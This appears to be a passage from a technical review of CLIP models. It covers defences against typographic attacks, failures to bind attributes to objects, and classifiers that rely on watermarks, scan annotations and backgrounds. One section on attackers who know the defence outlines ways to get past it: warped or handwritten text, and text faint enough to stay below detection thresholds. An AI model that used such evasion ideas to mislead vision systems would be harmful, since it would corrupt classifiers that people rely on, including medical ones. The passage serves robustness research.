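The newer method does better on average across five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. The learned prefix in this table is a trained defence that changes the text prompts. "Adaptive" is a version that leaves the heads unchanged on most ordinary pictures.

| | ImageNet-100, ordinary | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
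| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Learned prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Clarity Score, adaptive | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |
| Text Attribution Score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

The new method's lead on Disentangling is probably overstated. The rows don't all use the same pictures, since the individual models' percentages are multiples of 1/160 for no defence and the new method, but multiples of 1/180 for the prefix and Dyslexify. PAINT has a similar mismatch, with 110 and 103 pictures. Dyslexify also did better in its original evaluation, where the same five models averaged 70.7% on Disentangling.

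The results for the group's earlier method, which used random directions, allow a fairer comparison because all the figures for Disentangling are consistent with 180 pictures. The average was 51.3% without a defence, 67.8% with the prefix, 67.6% with a rerun of Dyslexify and 78.7% with the group's method. That is still a clear lead, but the margin over Dyslexify is 8 to 11 points, depending on which Dyslexify result is used, rather than the 19 in the table.

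A comparison with random heads supports the selection. For each model, the group suppressed 20 random sets of late heads, each as large as the set chosen by the Clarity Score. On average, this changed accuracy on pictures with text by −5 to +8 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 4 to 12 points. The chosen heads beat the best of the 20 random sets in every model, though only narrowly in ViT-bigG/14 (12.8 points to 12.6).

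That model also paid the highest price on ordinary pictures. Its accuracy there fell by 3.3 points, or by 2.9 on a half of the data that the group had held out. To reduce this loss, the adaptive version suppresses a selected head only when the head is unusually active. It measures the length φ of the vector that the head adds to the class token, and suppresses the head if

$$\frac{\varphi-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta$$

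where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of φ on pictures without text. If they are 2.0 and 0.5 and θ is 1.5, suppression starts at 2.75. In ViT-bigG/14 this cut the loss from 2.9 points to 0.4. Averaged over the five models, the loss became almost zero, but accuracy on Disentangling also dropped from 82.4% to 76.8%. The adaptive version isn't strictly label-free, since the group chose θ by measuring accuracy on labelled pictures with misleading text.

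The selected heads seem to detect the look of writing more than particular words. Scrambled letter shapes produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words in ViT-B/16 (a correlation of 0.98) and a similar one in ViT-H/14 (0.79). In ViT-B/16, even a blank border around the picture gave a useful ranking, so some of the smaller model's "text" heads may just attend to borders. Individual heads also respond to different words. In one pair of pictures, a head in layer 10 of ViT-B/16 responded to "cauliflower" but missed "pot", while a head in layer 11 covered "pot" but only part of "cauliflower". Suppressing a single head would therefore leave others that still respond to the writing.

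### Trained defences and a simple alternative

Most defences before Dyslexify required training. In 2022, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau proposed a learned projection, a matrix intended to separate what a picture shows from what is written in it. PAINT, also from 2022 and the source of the dataset's name, fine-tunes the model and then averages the old and new weights, much like the robust fine-tuning described earlier. Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix, from 2023, learns one extra token that goes before the category name in every prompt.

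Hufe and colleagues compared the prefix with their own method on ViT-L:

| ViT-L | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100, ordinary | Aircraft, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54.4% | 50.6% | 61.8% | 79.8% | 36.4% |
| Learned prefix | 62.2% | 82.8% | 71.8% | 81.7% | 32.9% |
| Dyslexify | 71.0% | 60.6% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 34.6% |

Neither method is better on every dataset. They trained the prefix on ImageNet-100-Typo and suspect it also learned something about those 100 categories, which would explain why it helped on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures and hurt on pictures of aircraft.

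The prefix changes only the text vectors, so it doesn't protect a linear probe or an image search that uses the image vector alone. Suppressing heads, sparse features, or the components of an edge-based circuit changes the image vector itself, so it can protect these uses too. *QuISE* (2026) points out that PAINT and Dyslexify can't be used on closed models because they require access to the model's weights or internal components. It proposes editing the picture instead. The method replaces influential text with unrelated words in two different ways, and changes the model's answer only if both edited pictures lead to the same new answer.

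There is an even simpler way to edit the picture. Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on each one and blurred every region it found. On ImageNet-100-Typo this beat their own method for all five models:

| | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H | ViT-g | ViT-bigG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.9% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 46.7% | 61.9% |
| Dyslexify | 66.8% | 72.2% | 75.3% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| Blurred text | 68.5% | 75.1% | 80.0% | 79.6% | 80.8% |

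Blurring the detected text changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 0.3 points. It requires running the detector on every picture, whereas removing heads adds no computation after the initial search. The comparison also covers only printed words in three common fonts, which should be easy to detect. Still, someone who only wants correct labels and can run a text detector doesn't need to know which heads process written words. The case for removing heads is stronger when every picture has to be processed with little computation, or when the aim is to understand the failure.

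### The loss of reading

A model with these heads removed is worse at reading when reading is the task. Hufe and colleagues tested this with pictures of single words, which the model had to match to a short list of candidates:

| | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H | ViT-g | ViT-bigG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.5% | 65.8% | 63.5% | 65.1% | 74.8% |
| Heads removed | 25.0% | 35.5% | 51.3% | 51.4% | 54.5% |

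They recommend the altered models only where being misled by text is a greater danger than failing to read it. The models may suit a skin-lesion classifier, but not a system that has to recognise products by their packaging or read shop signs. All these studies measure side effects by accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, which hardly reflects the loss of reading ability because few ImageNet categories depend on reading.

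After the repair, the larger models still recognise about half the words, so some written information evidently reaches the image vector by other routes. That information can still determine the model's answer. With the heads chosen using Liu and colleagues' random directions suppressed, ViT-L/14 chose the written word for 31% of the Disentangling pictures, compared with 48% before.

The adaptive version has the same trade-off. It suppresses the heads only when they are active, which is mostly when the image contains text, and it does so whether that text is misleading or informative.

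### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers normally test a defence against attacks designed to get around it. Hufe and colleagues did not, arguing that a typographic attack isn't differentiable, so an attacker can't use gradients to optimise it against the altered model. This is a weak reason, because an attacker can still try different words, fonts, sizes and positions and keep whatever works. Goh and colleagues found some of the first attacks this way, by going through category names.

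*Label-Free Localization* lists heavily warped text, handwriting and very low contrast as plausible ways around its defence, along with text that acts through heads the method didn't select. An attacker facing the adaptive version could also look for text faint enough to keep each head just below its threshold but clear enough to change the answer.

The defences have also been tested on a narrow range of models. The classification tests all used OpenCLIP transformers or a medical model built on one, while the original attack was on an OpenAI ResNet, which has no stack of attention layers in which to look for such heads. Both methods protect the class token, but many vision-language models use the patch tokens instead, so written words can still reach those models after the repair.

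## Why CLIP mixes up which attribute belongs to which object

CLIP can usually tell that a picture contains a cube, a sphere, something red and something blue, but it is much worse at telling whether the cube is the red one. Connecting each attribute with the right object is called binding.

The simplest way to encode such a picture is to add up one vector per concept:

$$x=u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{cube}}+u_{\text{blue}}+u_{\text{sphere}}$$

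A blue cube with a red sphere has the same four terms, so it gets the same sum. No caption could then match one picture better than the other. Researchers call such a model a bag of words, or a bag of concepts.

Multiplication can preserve the pairing. Suppose each concept is a single number, with red as 1, blue as 2, cube as 3 and sphere as 5. Adding the four numbers gives 11 for both pictures. Multiplying each colour by its shape before adding gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13 for the red cube and blue sphere, and 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11 for the blue cube and red sphere.

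### Why training seldom corrects the mistake

A model that represents an image only as a bag of concepts can match it to the caption "a red cube and a blue sphere" unless the same batch also contains "a blue cube and a red sphere". The contrastive loss penalises the model for ignoring which colour goes with which shape only when a batch contains both captions. Such batches are presumably rare, even with 32,768 web captions in each.

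In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether models could still match pictures and captions after the words were shuffled or the pictures were cut into pieces and rearranged. They used two standard collections, COCO and Flickr30k. Most of the models tested, which included CLIP, lost little accuracy. They conclude that contrastive training gives a model little incentive to learn composition. This is an inference, because they shuffled only the test data, but training rewards the same kind of matching.

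### The tests of 2022

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 examples that four experts assembled by hand. Each has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model scores all four picture-caption pairs. It passes the text test if the right caption scores higher for both pictures, the image test if the right picture scores higher for both captions, and the group test if it passes both the text and image tests.

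| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Random scores | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

Random scores pass the group test one time in six, because the two correct combinations must be the top two of four.

CLIP's image score may be below chance because the two captions have almost the same vector, rather than because CLIP tends to match captions to the wrong picture. If the vectors are that similar, whichever picture scores higher with one caption will usually score higher with the other too. One of the two matches is then wrong, which is enough to fail the test, whereas random scores would sometimes get both right.

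Winoground also tests more than binding. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. CLIP did best on 26 examples with short captions such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", where its text score of 81% was slightly above the human score. In these captions, the swap changes the words themselves, so a bag of words, which ignores order, can help tell them apart.

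Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a much larger benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with more than 50,000 cases. In one part, the model must match a picture to one of two captions, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" or "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BLIP, another image-text model, reached 88%. When the wrong caption swapped the two objects in a relation, CLIP scored 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs.

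### Tests that a text-only model could pass

A person can reject the caption "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the image. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang et al., 2023) gave the captions from ARO and two similar benchmarks to two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that rates grammar. By choosing the higher-rated caption, these models beat the best of 17 CLIP models on 9 of 10 tasks.

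The shortcut in ARO casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones. CLIP did poorly even though the shortcut was available, but a later model that does well may only have learned to avoid odd sentences. Winoground doesn't have this weakness. Each of its captions is right for one of the two pictures, so a model that doesn't use the pictures can never pass the text test.

For their own benchmark, SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible wrong captions, and people removed any that were true. The researchers then balanced the set by how much more plausible one caption was than the other. For example, if the right caption was more plausible by a certain margin in 50 examples, and the wrong caption was more plausible by the same margin in only 20, they kept 20 of each. The final set has 7,512 examples.

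*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports that CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 80% when the wrong caption replaces a concept, 73% when it adds one and 62% when it swaps two. Only the swaps test structure, because a model that treats a caption as a bag of concepts can still detect a missing or extra one.

These scores come from one small model from 2021 and may not hold for SigLIP 2 or Perception Encoder. But scale and a different loss have not removed the problem. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes bag-of-words behaviour in larger CLIP models and in SigLIP ViT-L/14, and *ABE-CLIP* (2025) still describes CLIP failing to connect "green" with "vintage car".

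### Information lost in the comparison

A bag-of-words result could mean that the image and text vectors don't encode which attribute belongs to which object, or that both encode it but their similarity doesn't reflect it. To distinguish these cases, Koishigarina and colleagues examined the image and text vectors separately. They used computer-generated scenes with two objects and fitted linear probes to predict, for example, the colour of the cube. They then tested the probes on combinations of colour and object absent from the training data.

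| Scenes | Probe on image vectors | Probe on text vectors | Right caption chosen over swapped one | The same, after a linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple shapes) | 96% | 100% | 58% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 99% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, random positions) | 95% | 100% | 50% | 94% |

Guessing would give the probes 12% or 25%, and would give 50% in the two caption columns.

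An invented example with three numbers shows how both vectors can contain the answer while their similarity misses it. Suppose the first number lists the concepts. Images encode the pairing in the second number, and texts encode it in the third:

| | Vector | Similarity with the image | After exchanging the last two numbers of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | | |
| Right caption | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 1.00 |
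| Swapped caption | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.64 | 0.28 |

The linear correction, LABCLIP, similarly uses a learned matrix *A*, replacing the similarity *x*·*t* with *x*·*At*. Koishigarina and colleagues kept both encoders frozen, initialized *A* as the identity matrix, and trained it with the contrastive loss on batches that included swapped captions. As a further check, they compared the weights of the image probes with those of the text probes. The cosine similarity between them rose from 0.09–0.20 before the correction to 0.65–0.78 after it.

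The probe results make CLIP look better at binding than it is. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to list the attributes in a scene without assigning them to objects. Probes on these encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for text. In a later study, similar probes reached 71% on a CLIP image encoder with random weights. Some information about which attributes belong to which objects evidently survives in a network that never learned to represent it, so 12% is too low a baseline.

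A search task gives better evidence. The task is to tell whether a picture of many green spheres and red cubes also contains a red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors was more than 80% accurate with up to 35 objects, while an untrained encoder and zero-shot prompts stayed at chance. In principle, exact counts could solve this without binding, because a red sphere raises the counts of both red objects and spheres. But this explanation is unlikely because CLIP counts poorly.

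The image encoder also contributes to these errors. As Koishigarina and colleagues added objects to CLEVR scenes, image probe accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60%, while text probe accuracy stayed above 80%.

### The case for a fault in the neurons

*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) traces the problem to an earlier stage, the image encoder. It argues that neurons that respond to several concepts blur those concepts together, and that this superposition makes it harder to bind attributes to objects.

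They ran 500 pictures of simple shapes through ViT-L/14 and took the 30 that activated each neuron most. They then counted how often each of 16 features (five shapes, six colours and five positions) occurred in those pictures, and turned the counts into shares that add up to one. One neuron in layer 16 favoured circles, squares and pink. For each pair of features, they measured superposition over the 1,000 most selective neurons:

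$$S(f_1,f_2)=\sum_{i}\big(a^{(i)}_{f_1}+a^{(i)}_{f_2}\big)$$

Here *a* is a feature's share for neuron *i*. Pairs with a higher *S* tended to have average image vectors that were closer together and easier to confuse, though Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues call the correlation weak.

More fundamentally, *S* can't distinguish shared neurons from separate ones. Two neurons that each respond half to red and half to square contribute 2 to *S*, as do one neuron that responds only to red and another that responds only to square. The study's error rate also measures whether features are confused with each other, rather than whether CLIP attaches the right colour to the wrong shape. The "neurons" are coordinates of the MLPs' output, not hidden-layer units, and the study didn't change any of them to see whether binding improved.

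The two accounts disagree about whether the binding reaches the image vector. In scenes with two objects, a linear probe can recover the binding and correcting the text vectors helps. Neither would be possible if shared neurons had destroyed the binding, so these results favour Koishigarina and colleagues. The results are still compatible with neurons that respond to several concepts, because a probe can combine hundreds of coordinates. Superposition might also contribute to the losses in crowded scenes, but the workshop study doesn't test that.

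### Why the two encoders disagree

To investigate why CLIP's two encoders represent the pairing differently, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, first looked at how the vectors are built. Adding an average vector for each of the two objects reproduced up to 84% of the variance in CLIP's image vectors and 92% in its text vectors. Adding only vectors for the colours, shapes and other concepts reproduced up to 71% for images and 84% for text. The vectors therefore include a component for "red cube" in addition to those for "red" and "cube".

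Probes depend on this component. Subtracting the concept vectors from the image vectors reduced the probes' accuracy on concepts to 5%, but they still identified objects with 85% accuracy. Subtracting the object vectors reduced object accuracy to 1%.

Uselis and colleagues then trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its concepts, and tested them on objects missing from the training set. The predicted image vectors usually contained the right concepts, but object accuracy never exceeded 20%. A network trained on CLIP's vectors for a red cube and a blue sphere couldn't reliably predict its vector for a red sphere. They infer that CLIP has no general rule for combining concepts and in effect memorises each combination. If the image and text encoders memorise combinations separately, their vectors won't necessarily match for combinations that rarely appeared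 in both an image and its caption during training.

The success of the linear correction is hard to reconcile with this, unless the correction also fails on unfamiliar combinations. Koishigarina and colleagues note that their CLEVR test measured only binding, not generalisation to new combinations, so it can't show whether the correction fails on them.

The dual-encoder design can learn a general rule for binding attributes to objects. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of small transformers from scratch on synthetic scenes and tested them on unseen objects. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them to bind reliably. With 2,500 or more, they needed about 30%, except in the largest setting, with 125,000 objects, where they needed closer to 40%. In the successful models, a sum of concepts plus a product of concepts described the vectors well. The product resembles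 the multiplication in the cube and sphere example. Across about 500 models, those that fitted this form better also generalised better.

These models had an easier task than CLIP because they were trained directly to identify which objects were in a scene. Web captions rarely provide such direct training, and they probably cover far less than 30% of the possible combinations of attributes and objects.

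### What generalisation requires of the vectors

The proof mentioned earlier, that prompts can work on new combinations only if concepts add up at right angles, seems to point the other way. In it, Uselis and colleagues assume a fixed encoder and *k* concepts with two values each, such as colour, shape and size. Gradient descent trains a linear classifier for each concept on some of the combinations. The proof makes three demands:

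1. The classifiers must be able to represent every combination.
2. After training on a permitted subset, they must be right about all combinations.
3. Training on a different permitted subset must leave every predicted probability unchanged.

The permitted subsets are either all those containing a fixed number of combinations, just over half the total, or those containing one starting combination and *k* others that each differ from it in one concept. With three concepts, a subset of the second kind could be a small red cube, a large red cube, a small blue cube and a small red sphere. The classifiers then have to be right about the remaining four combinations, including a large blue sphere.

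Under these assumptions, the vector of a combination *c* must have the form

$$z_c=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_{i,c_i},\qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0})\cdot(u_{j,1}-u_{j,0})=0\ \text{ for } i\neq j$$

This is roughly because gradient descent moves towards the boundary with the widest margin. If changing the shape must never alter the colour score, it has to move the vector parallel to the colour boundary, and so at right angles to the colour direction. Conversely, vectors of this form are enough to meet the requirements. The space also needs at least as many dimensions as there are concepts.

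Real encoders partly match the ideal form. Across CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, sums of concept vectors explained about 40 to 60% of the relevant variance, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. The directions for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Models closer to the ideal form were also more accurate on unseen combinations. A model that doesn't fully match it may still generalise, because no practical classifier has to keep exactly the same probabilities after retraining.

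The apparent conflict arises because the proof describes each picture by one colour, one shape and one size, which Uselis and colleagues acknowledge doesn't capture binding. Attributes can't be mixed up when a picture has only one object. If it has two, a classifier can still detect "red" from a sum, whatever else is present, but the vector must include something more, such as a product, to show which object is red.

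### Negation and spatial relations

CLIP also gives "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" nearly the same vector. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* attributes this to the bag-of-words strategy and to the rarity of negation in captions, since people seldom describe what a picture doesn't show. Fine-tuning on artificial examples of negation is not a safe remedy, because some models trained this way returned pictures unrelated to the query.

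Judging spatial relations seems to require information about location that binding a colour to an object does not. *BindCLIP* (2026) describes a scoring method that records how strongly each word is matched with each patch. One experiment kept the total for each word and each patch but removed the information about which words matched which patches. If "dog" had been matched only with the left half of a picture and "tree" only with the right, each word would now be matched equally with both halves. Accuracy fell by 4.7 to 14.3 points on four kinds of spatial test, but by at most 2.6 points on tests of negation, swapped roles and replaced objects or attributes. On ARO, the effects were under one point.

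Koishigarina and colleagues' linear correction also left spatial performance unchanged unless they trained it on spatial examples, so fixing attribute binding doesn't automatically fix relations.

### Training on swapped captions

If batches rarely contain the swapped caption, an obvious remedy is to put it there. Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed adding such "hard negatives" when fine-tuning CLIP, both captions with words exchanged and pictures that closely resemble one another. Koishigarina and colleagues compared the resulting model, NegCLIP, with their linear correction, using ViT-B/32 for both:

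| | CLIP | NegCLIP, trained on COCO | Linear correction, trained on COCO | Linear correction, trained on CC3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| ARO, relations | 63% | 81% | 82% | 78% |
| ARO, word order (Flickr30k) | 60% | 91% | 84% | 83% |
| ARO, word order (COCO) | 48% | 86% | 81% | 73% |
| SugarCrepe, added concept | 73% | 87% | 81% | 83% |
| SugarCrepe, replaced concept | 80% | 85% | 82% | 80% |
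| SugarCrepe, swapped concepts | 62% | 75% | 74% | 68% |

The word-order tests offer five captions, so guessing would give 20%.

NegCLIP gained 31 and 38 points on ARO's two word-order tests, where the wrong captions are shuffled much like its training negatives, but only 5 to 14 points on SugarCrepe. A model trained to reject shuffled captions can partly succeed by giving awkward sentences low scores regardless of the picture, and this also raises its ARO score. Hsieh and colleagues concluded that earlier tests had "hugely overestimated" the gains from hard negatives.

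Part of the remaining gain may come from familiarity with the data, since SugarCrepe uses pictures and captions from COCO. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained their correction on CC3M, a collection of web images, the improvement on swapped concepts fell from 12 points to 6, and the one on replaced concepts disappeared. They still see the CC3M results as evidence of better binding. The 6-point gain on swaps supports that, but the results are far from the near-perfect scores on synthetic scenes. The correction also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects.

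Other methods change how CLIP compares the picture with the caption. *ABE-CLIP* describes one that adds a module for matching objects and another that splits a caption into phrases and scores each separately. It argues that splitting isn't enough, because CLIP may still match a single phrase like "green vintage car" badly to the picture.

### What a failed prompt means

Even when CLIP scores the prompt "a red cube and a blue sphere" no higher than "a blue cube and a red sphere", the image vector may still encode which colour belongs to which object. One way to check is to train a probe on labelled images to predict the cube's colour, then test it on colour-shape combinations left out of training. The same probe trained on features from an encoder with random weights provides a baseline. If the probe does clearly better with CLIP's features, it can replace the prompt.

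Correcting the text vectors is more practical for a search system that has to accept arbitrary text, because the user can keep the stored image vectors instead of running the image encoder again. The correction needs testing on ordinary photographs and on combinations missing from its training data, where its benefit is much less certain than on scenes of coloured shapes.

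## Backgrounds, watermarks and social bias in the features

A classifier built on frozen CLIP features can give the right answer by relying on a cue that merely correlates with that answer in the data, such as a habitat, a watermark or the make of a scanner. Test accuracy can't reveal this if the test and training pictures come from the same source, because the cue predicts the label in both. Some of these cues are invisible to people. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that traces of how a camera took a picture, or how software processed it, affect an encoder's results when those traces correlate strongly with the labels.

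### X-rays and garbage trucks

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) takes its name from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its owner. The researchers fitted a classifier to the features of PubMedCLIP, a ResNet-50 version of CLIP that its developers had trained further on radiology images and captions, to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. All the positive images came from a collection on GitHub, and most of the negative ones came from an older collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

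The classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative pictures) was 88.6%. All 70 positive pictures in the test set came from GitHub, while 45 of the 70 negative ones came from the NIH and the other 25 from GitHub. A classifier that ignored the lungs and labeled every GitHub picture "COVID-19" and every NIH picture negative would therefore have a balanced accuracy of 82%. On the GitHub pictures alone, the real classifier scored 75.2% and gave a false alarm for 40% of the negatives. That rate is imprecise because it is based on only 25 pictures, but a diagnostic tool with a false-alarm rate near 40% would be useless.

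This check requires knowing where each picture came from. Kauffmann and colleagues also used an attribution method, BiLRP, that needs neither the sources nor any labels. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides an output among the units that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP does this for the similarity of two pictures *x* and *x′*:

$$\text{BiLRP}=\sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x))\otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

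Here Φ<sub>*k*</sub> is coordinate *k* of the feature vector, and ⊗ multiplies each region's share in one picture by each region's share in the other. Suppose a coordinate is 3 for one X-ray, with 2 from a printed label and 1 from the lungs. For another X-ray it is 2, with 1.5 from the label and 0.5 from the lungs. The coordinate then adds 3 × 2 = 6 to the similarity. The two labels account for 2 × 1.5 = 3 of that, and the two pairs of lungs for only 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

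In the pairs of COVID-19 X-rays that Kauffmann and colleagues show, much of the similarity came from written annotations on the scans. The classifier may also have used other differences between the collections, so the annotations may not explain every false alarm.

OpenAI's own ResNet-50 CLIP had the same tendency. Two photographs of garbage trucks had similar vectors partly because of a written logo in the corner. To measure the effect, Kauffmann and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck, then put the logo on every test picture so that it no longer gave any information. They also trained classifiers on 16 kinds of fish and tested them only on pictures that included people, after rebalancing the categories:

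| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, logo on every picture | Fish | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP, repaired | 85.2% | 85.0% | | |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn without captions by matching altered copies of the same picture. The logo hardly affected them, but pictures with people did.

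Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP by deleting the channels in an early layer that responded most to text, which recovered almost all the lost accuracy. They did not report the same repair for the X-rays, and the truck test doesn't show how much reading ability the model lost.

They argue that such shortcuts come less from the data than from the learning method, since matching images to captions rewards attention to text and faces. The comparison only partly supports this, because CLIP also learned from different images than the other encoders.

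### Attributing a score to sparse features

BiLRP shows where in a picture the evidence lies. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, ask which features the evidence passes through. They trained sparse autoencoders on the final class token of several CLIP transformers, with 30,000 features of which 64 could be active at once. They estimate how much feature *j* contributes to the similarity *y* between a picture and a prompt as

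$$R_j=a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

where *a<sub>j</sub>* is the feature's activation. If the activation is 2 and the similarity rises at a rate of 0.01 per unit of activation, *R* is 0.02, so switching the feature off should lower the similarity by about 0.02. This is an approximation, because the similarity isn't a linear function of the activation. It does take account of normalisation, though. Strengthening one feature changes the length of the whole vector and so reduces the share of the others, which a plain dot product between the feature's direction and the prompt would miss.

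To find unexpected dependencies, they recorded each feature's usual *R* on pictures of each ImageNet category. They then took pictures of other things that still scored high for the category's name, and flagged any feature whose *R* was more than three standard deviations above its usual value. For example, they would flag a feature that usually contributes 0.005 to the "crane" score, with a standard deviation of 0.002, if it contributed 0.015 on a picture of something else.

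Dreyer and colleagues reviewed the flagged features by hand and found 76 cases that involved words with several meanings, 78 that involved compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", 21 that involved text in the picture, and 57 spurious correlations. The first two groups, about two-thirds of the failures, arose from the language of the prompt, and better prompts helped only with these. Longer descriptions raised the rate at which a true picture outscored a misleading one by 13.5 percentage points for ambiguous words but did not change it for spurious correlations.

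Dreyer and colleagues also compared text prompts with linear classifiers trained on the image vectors. Prompts were less affected by spurious cues but more affected by ambiguity and by writing in the pictures. The choice of test pictures may have contributed to this pattern. The team found the ambiguous cases by looking for pictures that misled text prompts, and the spurious cases included 50 artefacts already known from ImageNet, which a classifier trained on ImageNet pictures is likely to learn.

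For their medical case, they trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the image vectors of WhyLesionCLIP, the skin-lesion model that researchers had also attacked with written words. Two of the classifier's most influential features responded to red and pink tones. When they doubled the red channel of the test pictures, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9% and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, evidently because redness counted as a sign that a lesion was harmless.

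For the repair, they estimated a red direction *u* as the difference between the average vectors of very red and less red pictures of harmless lesions. During training, they moved every picture's vector *x* by a random amount along it:

$$x'=x+\alpha\,(p-0.5)\,u$$

Here *p* is a random number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength. The random movement is unrelated to the diagnosis, so a classifier that gives *u* a large weight makes more errors, and training reduces that weight. With the repaired classifier, extra red lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

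Dreyer and colleagues describe the cue as a red background, but doubling the red channel also changes the lesion's colour, so the test can't separate the effect of the background from that of the lesion. After the repair, one of the red features counted in favour of melanoma, which could be medically correct because some melanomas are red. Attribution revealed a dependency that wasn't visible in the accuracy, but deciding whether it was a mistake required medical knowledge.

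### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues introduced the CounterAnimal dataset in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). It tests how much a model relies on backgrounds without looking inside the model. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a site where people record sightings, grouped by whether the background is common or uncommon for the animal. A CLIP model recognised about 98% of the polar bears on snow and 71% of those on grass. Wang and colleagues also found that networks trained on ImageNet labels lost less accuracy than CLIP did on the uncommon backgrounds, which seemed to contradict CLIP's reputation for robustness.

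However, a CLIP model's own accuracy determined which backgrounds counted as hard, so the test is harder for CLIP than for other models by construction. A test set built from another network's errors might have favoured CLIP.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from backgrounds. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, sorted the errors of CLIP ViT-B/16 by cause. Their method groups similar patch tokens into clusters, blocks the class token's attention to one cluster at a time, and records how far the image's similarity to a prompt falls. This gives a heatmap of the regions that contribute to the similarity. If the heatmap for the wrong answer mostly covers the background, the error counts as background-driven.

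By this measure, CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background caused only 6.2% of the errors on easy pictures and 7.3% of those on hard ones. The background therefore caused errors on 2.0% of all easy pictures and 3.4% of all hard ones, a difference that would explain about a tenth of the gap in error rates. Most errors confused similar species, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

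The method probably misses some of the background's influence. CLIP may mistake a polar bear on grass for another animal because the snow that normally raises the "polar bear" score is absent. The heatmap for the wrong label would then cover the bear, so the method would not count the error as background-driven. Similarly, a jaguar's spots may explain most of its similarity to "cheetah", while the grassland behind it adds the small difference that decides between "cheetah" and "jaguar".

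*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tests this more directly by using a mask to remove the background before classification. The gap was still about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, both strong models. The animals in the two groups must also differ in other ways, perhaps in pose or size.

Backgrounds can still affect CLIP's accuracy. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that, on the Waterbirds test, OpenAI's model recognised 88% of waterbirds on water but only 70% on land. Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet categories in 20 new settings. ViT-B/16's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points, though a few categories lost almost nothing and a few lost more than 50 points. The editor may also have altered the objects, but the size of the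 drop suggests that background matters more than the heatmaps imply.

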